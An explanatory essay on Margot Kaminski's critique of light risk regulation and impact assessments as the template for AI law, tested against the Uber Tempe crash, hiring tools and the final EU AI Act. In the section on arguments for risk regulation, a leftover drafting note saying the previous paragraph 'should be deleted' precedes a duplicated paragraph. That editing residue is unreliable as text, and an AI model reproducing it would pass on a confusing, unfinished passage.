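# Margot Kaminski's critique of risk regulation as the model for AI law

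## What risk regulation is and why lawmakers chose it for AI

Risk regulation is law meant to prevent or reduce future harms, usually across a whole system or population, rather than to remedy harm already done. Governments have used it for food additives, medicines, toxic chemicals and nuclear reactors. More recently, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have turned to it for artificial intelligence, including software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care.

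Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, examined that turn in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. Kaminski posted a draft in August 2022, and the *Boston University Law Review* published the article in 2023 (103 B.U. L. Rev. 1347). The website Lawfare published a shorter version, *The Developing Law of AI*, in April 2023. Kaminski argues that lawmakers in the United States and Europe were converging on one light form of risk regulation, in which companies largely assess and reduce the risks of their own systems. In Kaminski's view, that choice brings weaknesses known from other fields, or "policy baggage", and neglects tools that might make up for them, such as licensing, liability and individual rights.

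The article compares five instruments: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law; the EU AI Act; the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2022; a Washington State bill on automated decisions by public agencies; and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. Only the GDPR was binding law when Kaminski wrote, so the convergence was mostly among proposals and guidance. The AI Act was still a draft, neither American bill had passed, and the NIST framework is voluntary.

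### The definition and the three groups of tools

The same event can be seen as a harm or as a risk. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was apparently looking at a phone. Seen as a harm, the crash has one victim and one negligent driver. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

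An account of the crash in terms of risk focuses mainly on Uber. The company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, although people who supervise reliable machines are known to stop paying attention. It had also overridden the car's built-in automatic braking, which Volvo's tests showed would have prevented the crash in seventeen cases out of twenty. Kaminski thinks this second account is in many ways more accurate. It also points to measures that a regulator could have required beforehand.

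Risk regulation usually acts *ex ante* (before the harm occurs), addresses whole systems, and measures success by totals, such as deaths per year, rather than by what happened to one person. Kaminski sorts its tools into three groups.

*Precautionary measures* keep a technology out of use until someone shows that it is safe enough. The strictest is a ban, such as the Delaney Clause, which the US Congress adopted in 1958 and which in effect banned any food additive that research had shown might cause cancer. Licensing is more common. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence that a drug is safe and effective before a company may sell it. A milder version is the regulatory sandbox, where a company may test a new product under supervision without the usual threat of enforcement.

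*Risk assessment and mitigation* allows the technology but requires the developer to look for problems and reduce them. For a hiring tool, that could mean checking the training data, testing whether the tool marks down women, and recording what the company did about any problems it found. Developers usually do this through an impact assessment, a documented review of a system's risks and the steps taken to reduce them.

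*Post-market measures* apply once a product is in use. Regulators can monitor it, recall it or withdraw its licence. Kaminski also includes measures that limit the damage when something goes wrong, such as kill switches, emergency training, and thresholds at which an operator must shut a system down.

Kaminski defines risk regulation broadly. Many scholars use the term only for the assessment and mitigation of risks, and some only for cost-benefit analysis. Kaminski's definition also covers the FDA's drug approvals, so the complaint about AI law concerns its choice of tools, not the fact that it regulates risk. Kaminski objects that AI law uses mostly impact assessments and neglects the other tools, and calls this approach risk regulation "lite". But Kaminski concedes that nearly all law could count as risk regulation in some sense, and scholars disagree about whether tort law, under which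 injured people sue for compensation, belongs in the category.

### The case for using it on AI

Supporters of risk regulation usually begin with the problems of waiting for harm and letting the victim sue. For example, a job applicant may suspect that a ranking tool rejected a good application because of a disability. The applicant has to show that the tool caused the rejection, but its workings are hard to understand and the vendor may treat them as a trade secret. The programmers can reply that they did not foresee the result. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer points out that developers sometimes want a system to reach decisions they could not have foreseen, and advertise this as a benefit. Expert witnesses may also cost too much to justify a lawsuit over one job.

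Many victims will never suspect that an AI system has harmed them. In 2019 researchers described in *Science* an algorithm that large American health systems used to pick out patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted future costs to measure medical need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. This cut the number of Black patients it identified for extra care by more than half. Patients it passed over had no obvious way of finding out, but the developer could fix the problem for everyone by predicting something other than cost.

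Kaminski explains the appeal of environmental law as a model in similar terms. The damage from pollution is also spread over many people and hard to trace to one source, and some of it is only a risk of future injury. No single victim has much reason to pay for a lawsuit, and the company that causes the damage doesn't bear its full cost. Some trade-offs, such as those between efficiency and fairness, may also need to be settled for society as a whole, and a legislature or an agency is arguably better placed to do that than a judge deciding a dispute between two parties.

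Risk regulation also has the advantage that it can apply before a system is released. A regulator who sets requirements for data, testing or design at that stage doesn't have to prove who caused a particular harm. The requirements also protect people who would never have gone to court.

Kaminski had made some of these arguments in earlier work on the GDPR and on impact assessments, and the 2023 article is partly self-criticism. Kaminski still finds the arguments "often quite convincing" but says that they, "including mine", mostly left out what else comes with choosing risk regulation. In the conclusion, Kaminski doubts that dropping risk regulation would improve matters, because other legal tools also fit AI harms poorly.

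The arguments for risk regulation show why lawsuits alone are not enough, but they don't show why companies should assess themselves.

That last paragraph slipped into the first person and should be deleted; this one replaces it:

These arguments show why lawsuits alone are not enough, but not why companies should assess themselves. Andrew Tutt, another legal scholar, for example, wanted an "FDA for algorithms" that would license them before release. Supporters admit that regulators face some of the same obstacles as plaintiffs. Agencies know less about the technology than the companies do. They can predict that AI systems will fail, but it is much harder to predict how, so standards are difficult to write in advance.

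### Four models of risk regulation

Lawmakers who choose risk regulation still have to decide which kind to use. Kaminski describes four models, which differ in their purpose and in who is accountable to whom.

**Quantitative assessment** comes from American federal agencies. Kaminski dates it to the 1960s to 1980s, while *Genealogies of Risk* (Boyd, 2012), a history of the idea, places its rise to prominence between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s. Before then, regulators mostly thought in terms of safety and danger, and considered numerical risk estimates too uncertain to base decisions on. Under the new approach, agencies defined risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, and typically weighed the result against the cost of regulating. They use this method to decide which risks justify a rule. The burden of proof falls on the agency, which must defend its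 figures to the courts and to the White House officials who review major rules. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show an unreasonable risk before it could even order tests on a chemical, whereas the Delaney Clause had put the burden on companies.

**Public disclosure** is the model used by the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the American law that requires an environmental impact statement before certain projects begin. The public can comment on the statement, and one of its main purposes is to provoke debate. Under this model, the body behind the project answers to the people it may affect. Critics object that the duty is only procedural, because a body that has honestly described the damage may still cause it.

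**Allocating enforcement by risk** is the British model. It began when the UK government asked the businessman Philip Hampton to find ways to reduce the burden of inspections without lowering standards. Hampton (2005), in *Reducing administrative burdens*, found that inspectors visited low-risk businesses too often and high-risk ones too rarely. One pet cemetery was getting eight visits a year. In 2002–03, local trading standards officers made over 72,000 inspections of low-risk businesses and only 35,000 of high-risk ones, leaving 40 per cent of the high-risk premises unvisited. Hampton proposed that no inspection should take place without a reason, and the review estimated that its proposals could remove about a million inspections a year.

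Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, describe how such a system works. The regulator decides what it is trying to protect and how much failure it will tolerate. It then estimates the danger in each firm's business and how well the firm's managers control it, turns these estimates into a score, and sends inspectors to the firms with the highest scores. Hampton wanted the regulator itself to answer to Parliament and the National Audit Office for its efficiency.

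Kaminski traces this model to Hampton's report, but Black and Baldwin note that Hampton endorsed methods that several British regulators already used. They also report a widespread view that risk-based supervision failed badly in the banking crisis of 2007–9. Kaminski calls the draft EU AI Act a clear descendant of the model. But Hampton took the existing rules as given and asked how to enforce them, while the AI Act uses levels of risk to decide which rules apply.

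**Enterprise risk management** comes from inside companies. A firm looks for whatever might lose it money or customers, or get it sued, reduces that risk, and repeats the process for as long as the product is in use, with staff answering to managers. Government can encourage this with guidance, as NIST does, or with the threat of penalties, but the process depends on the firm's own culture, especially on whether an employee can challenge a risky design without suffering for it.

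The list is not complete. For instance, Kaminski leaves out the strict, centralised regulation of nuclear reactors, because the drafters of AI laws have not borrowed from it.

### One hiring tool, three impact assessments

In 2014 Amazon began building a program to find promising job candidates, and trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the team had noticed that the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and penalised graduates of all-women's colleges. Amazon decided not to use it. Suppose a retailer now wants to introduce a similar tool, and the law requires an impact assessment. Kaminski traces that term to three origins, and the retailer would have to do different work under each.

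If the assessment follows the NEPA model, the retailer publishes a draft before the tool goes live, explaining what the tool does, what data it was trained on and which applicants might lose out. Job seekers, unions and researchers send in objections. The retailer responds, but the NEPA model doesn't require it to change the tool, and the process ends there unless the law adds a later check.

An assessment derived from licensing is written for a regulator, and applicants may never see it. The retailer, or the vendor that built the tool, records how the tool meets legal requirements on matters such as data quality and accuracy. In a strict version, an official must approve the file before anyone uses the tool. In a weaker version, the company certifies its own compliance and keeps the file in case the regulator asks for it. The company completes the assessment only once because it is a condition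 of release, though an inspector may later check whether the tool performs as the company promised.

Under enterprise risk management, the document is a working file for engineers, lawyers and the personnel department. It might contain unflattering error rates and an argument about whether to delay the launch. The team reopens it when the tool learns from new data, when the retailer uses it for a different kind of job, or when complaints come in. Internal checking can work. Amazon's own team found the bias, and the company dropped the tool. But the finding stayed inside the company until the press reported it in October 2018, three years later.

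It is hard to get all of this from one document. Engineers may write less frankly if they expect a journalist to read the file, and companies worry about giving away secrets. Public consultation is slow and expensive, so a retailer can't repeat it every time the tool changes, but an assessment done once will miss whatever goes wrong afterwards. A regulator comparing hundreds of tools will want standard measurements, which may leave out what applicants care about most.

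The three versions can even differ in whose risk they measure. The applicant risks losing a job unfairly, while the retailer risks a lawsuit or a scandal. A bias that no applicant can detect is unlikely to lead to either. Kaminski doubts that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf when nobody outside can check.

Advocates of impact assessments often have the NEPA version in mind, while lawmakers have mostly proposed the other two. The GDPR, for example, does not require a company to publish its assessment. A campaign for impact assessments can therefore succeed without giving the rejected applicant an assessment to read.

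## The weaknesses that risk regulation brings from other fields

Kaminski's criticism starts from the difference between a harm, which has already happened to somebody, and a risk, which may affect people nobody can yet identify. The Uber crash in Tempe can be described as both, and each description raises different legal questions.

Prosecutors treated the crash as a harm and asked what Vasquez, the backup driver, had done wrong. Investigators found that Vasquez had been streaming a video. Defence lawyers said Vasquez was only listening to it and was looking down at a work phone, as Uber required. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

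Viewing the crash as a risk puts Uber at the centre and draws on other findings. Coglianese and Crum (2025) note in *Leashes, not guardrails* that the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else, and it alerted Vasquez with only 0.2 seconds left. Volvo's automatic braking was overridden, so the car depended on Uber's software, which Uber had programmed to brake hard only if doing so was certain to avoid a crash entirely. Five days earlier, an operations manager had urged executives to put a second person back in each car and to cut the size of the fleet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, named Vasquez's inattention as the immediate cause but also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

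This second view is useful to regulators, but it assumes that self-driving cars will be on the road and that some people will die because of them. Human drivers kill more than 38,000 people a year in the United States. If self-driving cars killed 30,000 instead, the lower total would count as a success, even though different people would die, from different kinds of error.

Kaminski calls this effect *legal construction*, meaning that the legal tool lawmakers choose shapes how the law characterizes a technology and its harms. The argument about policy baggage is a prediction from the experience of regulating food, chemicals and nuclear reactors. Because AI laws borrow tools from those fields, they are likely to run into similar problems unless lawmakers correct for them. Some of the problems carry over to AI better than others.

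### Fixing a technology so that it can be used

The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin uses the term *techno-correctionism* for the habit of trying to fix a technology so that people can use it, without asking whether they should. Kaminski's examples include NarxCare, software that American doctors and pharmacists use to spot patients who may misuse opioids. It searches state prescription records for warning signs such as visits to several pharmacies, and at least eight states also use its machine-learning score for overdose risk. According to one study, the patients it marks as "doctor shoppers" are often cancer patients who have to see several specialists. Doctors can overrule the software, but law enforcement uses the same databases to look for overprescribers, so refusing treatment is safer for the doctor. Another legal scholar, Jennifer Oliva, found no scientific evidence that prescription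 monitoring reduces overdose deaths, yet Kaminski observes that few people seriously propose ending it.

The Delaney Clause took the opposite approach, keeping a suspect additive out of food however useful it was. The historian of risk William Boyd links the later adoption of cost-benefit analysis to a change in how regulators treated uncertainty. Regulators in the 1960s and 1970s often took it as a reason for caution, while their successors tended to assume they could calculate the risk. The older approach had its own drawbacks. As chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces of suspect substances, the zero-tolerance rule applied to more and more of them, and in 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause.

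Techno-correctionism is therefore more a weakness of light risk regulation than of risk regulation in general. Kaminski says the tendency is stronger in laws with fewer bans and licences. Even companies that assess themselves sometimes decide against a technology, as Amazon did with its hiring program. Keeping a technology out of use can also lead to deaths, for example if self-driving cars turn out to be safer than human drivers.

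### Harms that nobody can count

A regulator that defines risk as probability multiplied by harm tends to leave out harms it cannot quantify. The environmental law scholar Daniel Farber gives the example of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. Averages can also hide differences between people. For much of the twentieth century, regulators calculated acceptable exposures for an average person, who was almost always an adult white man. Women, children and anyone else whose body differed from that average got less protection than regulators had calculated.

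AI harms such as crashes and wrong doses of medicine are easy to count, and a stolen identity has a cost in dollars. The loss of dignity or autonomy is much harder to put a number on, as is the chance that someone will misuse leaked data years later. Kaminski points to a clause in the draft EU AI Act that required companies to test high-risk systems against "probabilistic thresholds", and asks how anyone could do that for a threat to dignity.

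This weakness carries over to AI in a different form. American agencies that regulate pollution often leave out what they can't measure, whereas the AI laws and proposals that Kaminski compared name broad values, such as fairness and fundamental rights, but mostly leave someone else to decide what counts as meeting them. Under the GDPR, the company whose system is in question often decides.

### Policy choices presented as science

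In 1995 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a "science charade" in the regulation of toxic chemicals, in which experts make policy decisions but present them as technical ones. In food safety, for example, regulators had studies of how much of a chemical animals could tolerate. To set a limit for people, they divided that amount by 100, a number that did not come from the studies. Dividing by 50 would have allowed more danger, and dividing by 500 would have allowed less. Boyd calls the regulators' approach more intuitive than scientific.

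Few outsiders can tell which parts of a decision are science and which are policy choices, so the public has little chance to object. Wagner also found that the charade causes delay, because agencies keep looking for a scientific answer to a question science can't settle.

The same thing can happen when someone tests a hiring tool for bias. Suppose two groups each send in 100 applications, and 50 people in one group and 30 in the other meet the job's requirements. A tool that picks exactly the qualified people treats every qualified applicant alike, but it selects one group at a much higher rate. To equalise the rates, the employer would have to turn away qualified people from one group, take unqualified people from the other, or reconsider the requirements, which may reflect past discrimination. American lawyers have argued for decades over whether equality means ignoring group membership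 or correcting for disadvantage, and an engineer who writes one measure of fairness into a test takes a side in that argument.

But somebody has to choose a measure, and a court deciding a discrimination case must make a similar choice. Publishing the number can help critics, because a factor of 100 is easier to challenge than an official's unexplained judgement. Wagner's point applies most strongly to AI laws that let private bodies or companies choose the measure out of public view.

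### Rare and extreme events

Dangers that nobody has thought of are hard to prepare for, and Farber argues that complex systems make the problem worse. The damage done by failures in these systems often comes closer to a *power law* than to a bell curve. Human heights follow a bell curve, so giants are practically impossible. In an illustration Farber borrows from a physicist, if heights followed a power law, most people would be very short, but nobody would be surprised to see someone a hundred feet tall.

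In one simple power law, the chance of an accident that does more than *x* dollars of damage is proportional to 1/*x*, so accidents above $10 million are only ten times rarer than accidents above $1 million. When a regulator multiplies probability by harm, accidents costing between $10 million and $100 million add as much to the total as those costing between $1 million and $10 million, and so does each further tenfold range. Much of the total risk may come from kinds of events that have never happened, so past records are a poor guide. Kaminski infers that this reasoning applies to AI because AI systems, together with the people who build and use them, are complex. She does not base the inference on data about AI accidents.

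Scholars who accept that the worst AI risks are unpredictable draw very different conclusions. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) wants regulators to give extra weight to worst-case outcomes, use several strategies that are unlikely to fail together, and experiment. For example, a regulator could pay members of the public to find flaws in high-risk systems, then plant some flaws to see whether anyone notices. Kolt would still weigh safety against what people lose when a useful technology stays off the market.

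In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) go further and call for new AI systems to need regulators' approval before release. They argue that rules for particular uses will always leave gaps, because nobody can control what people do with a general-purpose model. They cite an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. They also defend a *maximin* strategy, a rule for cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Kolt notes that Cass Sunstein, the law professor who has examined maximin in most detail, thinks it a poor guide to most public policy.

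Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sees unpredictability as a reason for lighter rules. According to HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*, Howell argues that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can forecast, that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that rules should deal with specific uses. This is reasonable if early mistakes are small and people can correct them. But in the disasters Kolt has in mind, such as an attack through the AI systems that control aviation, it would be too late to learn from the first mistake. Compensation would also come too late, which limits Kaminski's case for liability as well.

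### Compensation and the lessons of lawsuits

When risk regulation fails to prevent an injury, victims usually get no compensation. An impact assessment, for example, doesn't give them a way to sue. Kaminski thinks they lose not only money but also *civil recourse*, the ability to hold whoever injured them to account. People are also more likely to accept a legal system that gives them a hearing.

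Regulation can even remove a right to sue that people already had. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued under state law after a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter, and the US Supreme Court held that the federal law on medical devices blocked the claims. None of the five AI instruments that Kaminski compared protects companies in this way. But two of Kaminski's remedies, licensing and lawsuits, could conflict. If Congress created a federal licence for AI systems, companies would probably argue that the licence shields them from lawsuits, and Congress would need to say clearly that it doesn't.

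Regulators also learn from lawsuits what is going wrong. The legal scholar Douglas Kysar suggests that modern regulation may owe much of its sophistication to earlier court cases. Arbel and colleagues expect lawsuits over present harms to draw attention to faulty AI systems before those systems do wider damage. Kaminski warns that rules can stop developing without such cases.

Yet Kaminski concedes that American tort law will miss many AI harms, for the same reasons that first led scholars to risk regulation. The Supreme Court added another obstacle in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Court held that most of them could not sue for damages because TransUnion had not sent their files to anyone, so they had faced only a risk of harm.

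Liability therefore fills the gap best where the injury is visible and serious, as in Tempe, and worst where an applicant or a patient never learns of it. Even in the Tempe case, the public learned little from the courts, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family and no civil court ruled on the company's conduct. The official criticism came from the NTSB. Regulators can also get feedback by requiring companies to report accidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* recommends this as a way for regulators to hear of dangers they had not known to look for. But a company reports only what it recognises as an incident, while an injured person can sue over a harm the company did not recognise.

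### Flexible rules and the companies that shape them

Fixed rules go out of date quickly when technology changes. Many scholars, including Kaminski, have therefore recommended that regulators keep revising the rules with the help of the companies they regulate. This approach risks *capture*, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules come to serve the industry. The privacy scholar Ari Ezra Waldman argues that something like this happened in American privacy law, where companies produced symbols of compliance instead of real protection.

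The law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum nevertheless defend flexible rules. In *Leashes, not guardrails* they recommend *management-based regulation*, under which the law requires each company to run its own system for finding and controlling risks. They argue that AI systems differ too much and change too fast for a regulator to set limits in advance. For example, a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from learning to discriminate by postal code, and could stop a developer from checking whether it does. They compare a good law to a dog's leash, which allows the dog to move as long as someone holds the other end.

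Kaminski thinks companies' self-assessments need a capable outsider to check them, and she doubts that lawmakers will provide one. Uber's own staff saw the danger of putting one person in each car, and an operations manager reported it to executives, but Vasquez was still alone on the night of the crash. Coglianese and Crum agree that such a check is needed. In a handbook chapter, *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), they write that management-based regulation has worked in other varied industries, but that regulators of AI will need more money, talent and vigilance than usual. Coglianese has also warned that such rules can turn into box-ticking where oversight is weak, as The Regulatory Review's *AI Governance Starts at Home* (2026) reports. But nothing in the case for flexible rules shows that lawmakers will provide the oversight these rules need.

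### Whether stronger tools would work

Other critics doubt that the tools missing from AI law are practical. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing would each reduce the harm in question, and whether anyone could comply with them. Disclosure rules may demand information that companies cannot collect, and a register may use criteria that don't reflect how dangerous a system is. Auditors need to be independent of the companies they audit and need an agreed standard, which often doesn't exist.

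An agency that licensed general models would have to write standards without knowing how the models would eventually be used. An earlier policy brief on the same research, Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), warned that a licensing scheme could take years to set up and could leave the market to a few rich companies, because smaller ones could not afford to comply.

Guha and colleagues use biological weapons to illustrate the danger of a mismatch. They found that Wikipedia offered pointers much like those that chatbots had given in a widely reported experiment, so licensing chatbots might do little to prevent an attack. The experiment dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to what current models can do, but their general question of how much danger a system adds to what is already available still applies.

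Kaminski and Guha's group both start from the fact that people disagree about what fairness and safety require. Kaminski concludes that companies should not settle such questions in private, and Guha's group concludes that an agency will struggle to settle them in a licensing standard. Both conclusions can be true. These questions are hardest to settle for a general-purpose model and easier for a system with one job. Even Coglianese and Crum, who oppose most fixed rules for AI, accept that an AI-assisted car brake should pass the same performance test as any other brake. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) similarly advises lawmakers to identify the harm, and the party best placed to prevent it, as precisely as they can. This favours licensing particular uses over Arbel and colleagues' proposal to approve whole models, though licensing by use does little about dangers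 that appear only when people find new uses for a model.

### What Kaminski would add

Kaminski suggests directions for reform but does not draft a statute. One is *conditional licensing*, in which a regulator permits a technology only in certain circumstances or with certain safeguards. For example, a retailer might be allowed to use a hiring tool for warehouse jobs but not for management, provided that a person reads every rejected application. If the retailer broke that condition, the regulator could stop it from using the tool. The 2022 Algorithmic Accountability Act included a weaker version, in which companies would have set such limits for themselves.

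The abstract Kaminski posted in 2022 also mentions *design mandates*, which are legal requirements for how a company builds a system. For example, a rule for test cars could have required working emergency brakes. The kill switches and shutdown thresholds that the article recommends are also design mandates. Such rules suit known dangers, but they are the most open to the objection that fixed requirements soon go out of date.

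One response to the science charade is public participation, which brings disputed choices into the open. The Washington State bill would have let the public comment on an agency's assessment before officials approved it. But Kaminski worries that consultation could overburden the communities that AI systems are most likely to harm.

Kaminski presents liability and individual rights as additions to risk regulation. The most developed proposal is a right to contest an automated decision, which Kaminski had set out in earlier work with the legal scholar Jennifer Urban. It would give a rejected applicant a hearing without the expense of proving a tort, and regulators could use the complaints to find where a system is failing. The GDPR contains a version of this right, while the Algorithmic Accountability Act would only have made companies record whether they offered one. But a right to contest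 is of little use to people who don't know that a decision about them was automated, such as the patients whom the health-care algorithm passed over.

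## How the critique applies to the EU AI Act

Kaminski assessed the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is much longer. In July 2026, before most of the duties for high-risk systems took effect, lawmakers amended it through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

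Kaminski had four main complaints about the draft Act. Its risk tiers had sharp cutoffs, so systems just inside the high-risk tier were subject to many duties and those just outside to almost none. AI in products such as medical devices generally faced independent checks, but companies could do their own assessments of most systems that affect fundamental rights. Private standards bodies would decide what the draft's vague requirements meant in practice. The draft also gave no rights to people affected by AI systems.

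The GDPR shows that EU law can combine risk regulation with individual rights. It makes companies assess risky uses of personal data, and also lets people demand to see their data, contest some automated decisions, complain to a regulator, sue that regulator and sue the company. Some of the resulting cases reach the EU's top court, the Court of Justice. Complaints by one Austrian, Max Schrems, led the court to strike down two successive data agreements between the Commission and the United States.

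### A number for dignity

Under the Act, the vendor that built the retailer's hiring tool is the "provider" and the retailer is the "deployer". Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the vendor has to complete a conformity assessment before selling the tool. It sets up a quality management system, documents how the tool meets the requirements on data, accuracy, risk and human oversight, and plans how to monitor the tool after sale. No outside review is required, so the vendor declares its own compliance and adds the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys.

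Article 9 of the final Act keeps the draft's requirement for tests against "probabilistic thresholds". Such tests make sense for a brake, because an engineer can specify how often it may fail and run it until it is clear whether it meets that limit. It is hard to see what number would show that a hiring tool respects an applicant's dignity.

The vendor could promise that the tool will reject no more than 2 per cent of qualified people, but that measures accuracy. It could promise that selection rates for men and women will differ by no more than five percentage points, but that measures one kind of fairness. A promise that a person will read one in ten rejected applications comes closer to addressing the insult, since part of the insult is that nobody looked, but no person would read the other nine.

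Suppose the vendor defines the harm more narrowly, such as marking someone down for an employment gap caused by a disability, and accepts a probability of one in 10,000. If employers use the tool on two million applications, it can harm 200 people this way and stay within the accepted probability. Each of the 200 may have a discrimination claim, and a low error rate would not defeat it, because whether someone's rights were violated under EU law does not normally depend on whether the total harm stayed under a limit.

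The threshold has some use, since a vendor that never tests for this kind of error is unlikely to find the 200 people at all. Courts also weigh competing interests when they apply rights, because the law permits some interferences if they are proportionate. But a court does this when deciding a particular person's case, while the vendor does it in advance for people it will never meet.

The Act avoids the problem for one hiring practice by imposing a ban that doesn't depend on a measurement. It prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants. A vendor can't sell a tool that scores how enthusiastic a candidate looks on video, even if the tool is accurate.

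### What the final Act added

The emotion ban is one of several that negotiators added after 2021. They also banned building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet, and using only a person's profile to predict that they will commit a crime. Companies that break a ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is higher.

In July 2026 the European Union added bans to the AI Act, effective 2 December 2026, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans apply to the sale of a general image generator only if it can foreseeably produce such material and its provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. Making the sale of such a generator depend on safeguards is close to Kaminski's idea of conditional licensing, except that nobody has to apply for a licence.

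The bans are the best evidence against reading the Act as pure techno-correctionism, but they are narrow. With some exceptions, police may not use live facial recognition in public places, but the Act classes its use on recorded footage as high-risk rather than banning it. The distinction between "live" and "recorded" now matters a great deal to anyone selling these systems, and Kaminski objected to sharp boundaries of this kind.

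Negotiators let providers take a listed system out of the high-risk tier by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task such as putting résumés into a standard format. Nobody checks the decision beforehand, but the provider must record its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people can't be exempted this way, so a tool that ranks applicants stays high-risk. A proposal during the 2026 negotiations would have dropped the registration duty, but the European Union kept it and asked for less information.

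The Act also gained a fundamental rights impact assessment, in Article 27. Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must identify who might be harmed and how, and say what they will do if that harm occurs. They report the results to a regulator. This partly answers the objection that only vendors had to think about risk. But the duty covers only public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary retailer that uses a hiring tool doesn't have to do the assessment.

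Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models late, after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Developers of the largest models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These rules partly address the rare and extreme dangers that the 2021 draft was poorly suited to catch because it focused on intended uses. Developers still assess their own models and need no approval before release, though the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order changes.

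### Rights without redress

The final Act does give a rejected applicant some protection. The retailer must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them, which partly addresses the problem that victims never find out. Article 86 then lets an applicant ask the retailer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a person made the final choice, whereas the GDPR's main rule on automated decisions covers only those made solely by a machine.

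Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision, but no right to contest it, have it corrected or receive compensation. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of agency that removes unsafe products from the market. The authority takes the complaint into account in its general work, but the Act doesn't entitle the person who complained to a ruling.

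In March 2026, the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* put online *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by Kaminski and Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Kaminski and Selbst still find no individual right of redress in the Act, and they call this "bizarre" for a law that is supposed to protect fundamental rights. They also expect the omission to keep cases from reaching the Court of Justice, because the Act gives people no right to sue either the provider or the authority.

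The court may get some questions anyway. A Bulgarian court has already asked it about Article 86, in a consumer dispute over automatically generated mobile phone bills. A European applicant can also use the GDPR and the directives against discrimination at work. The directives shift the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. Kaminski and Selbst accept that these laws partly justify the Act's approach. Kaminski's objection therefore holds for the Act but would not hold for EU law as a whole.

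Liability law fills less of the gap than it might have. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused what the system did. The proposal covered any kind of damage that national law recognises, so it could have helped a rejected applicant. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

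The new Product Liability Directive survived, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to hand over evidence the court has ordered it to disclose, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help a victim win.

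Kaminski and Selbst mistakenly write that the EU has no harmonised product liability law to back up the Act. The EU has had one since 1985, and the new directive replaces it. The directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. The family of someone killed by a self-driving car would have a claim under it, while the 200 applicants would have to rely on other laws. Kaminski's point about compensation is now weak in Europe for physical harm but still strong for the harms that worried her most.

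### A product or a bureaucracy

Kaminski and Selbst argue that a law about fundamental rights works this way because it treats AI as a product. The EU's product safety system was built for things like toys and lifts. A lift has a maker and a purpose, and if it passes its tests and people use it as instructed, it should be safe in any building. But a hiring tool is part of a bureaucracy, so whether it treats people fairly depends on which jobs the retailer uses it for, who reads the rejections, and whether anyone has the time or authority to overrule it.

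The Act handles human oversight mostly through the instruction manual. The vendor decides how much oversight the tool needs and tells the retailer, who must follow the instructions and assign competent people to provide it. No one is clearly responsible for the tool and the personnel department as a single system.

The framing also affects who enforces the law. Finland's 2024 draft plan relied on ten existing market surveillance authorities, with the transport and communications agency as the point of contact. Italy proposed its cybersecurity agency. Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities, which have far more experience with rights. The 2026 amendments give product regulators a slightly larger role. An equality body that wants a company's AI Act documents must now request them from the market surveillance authority, although it keeps any power under other laws to ask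 the company directly.

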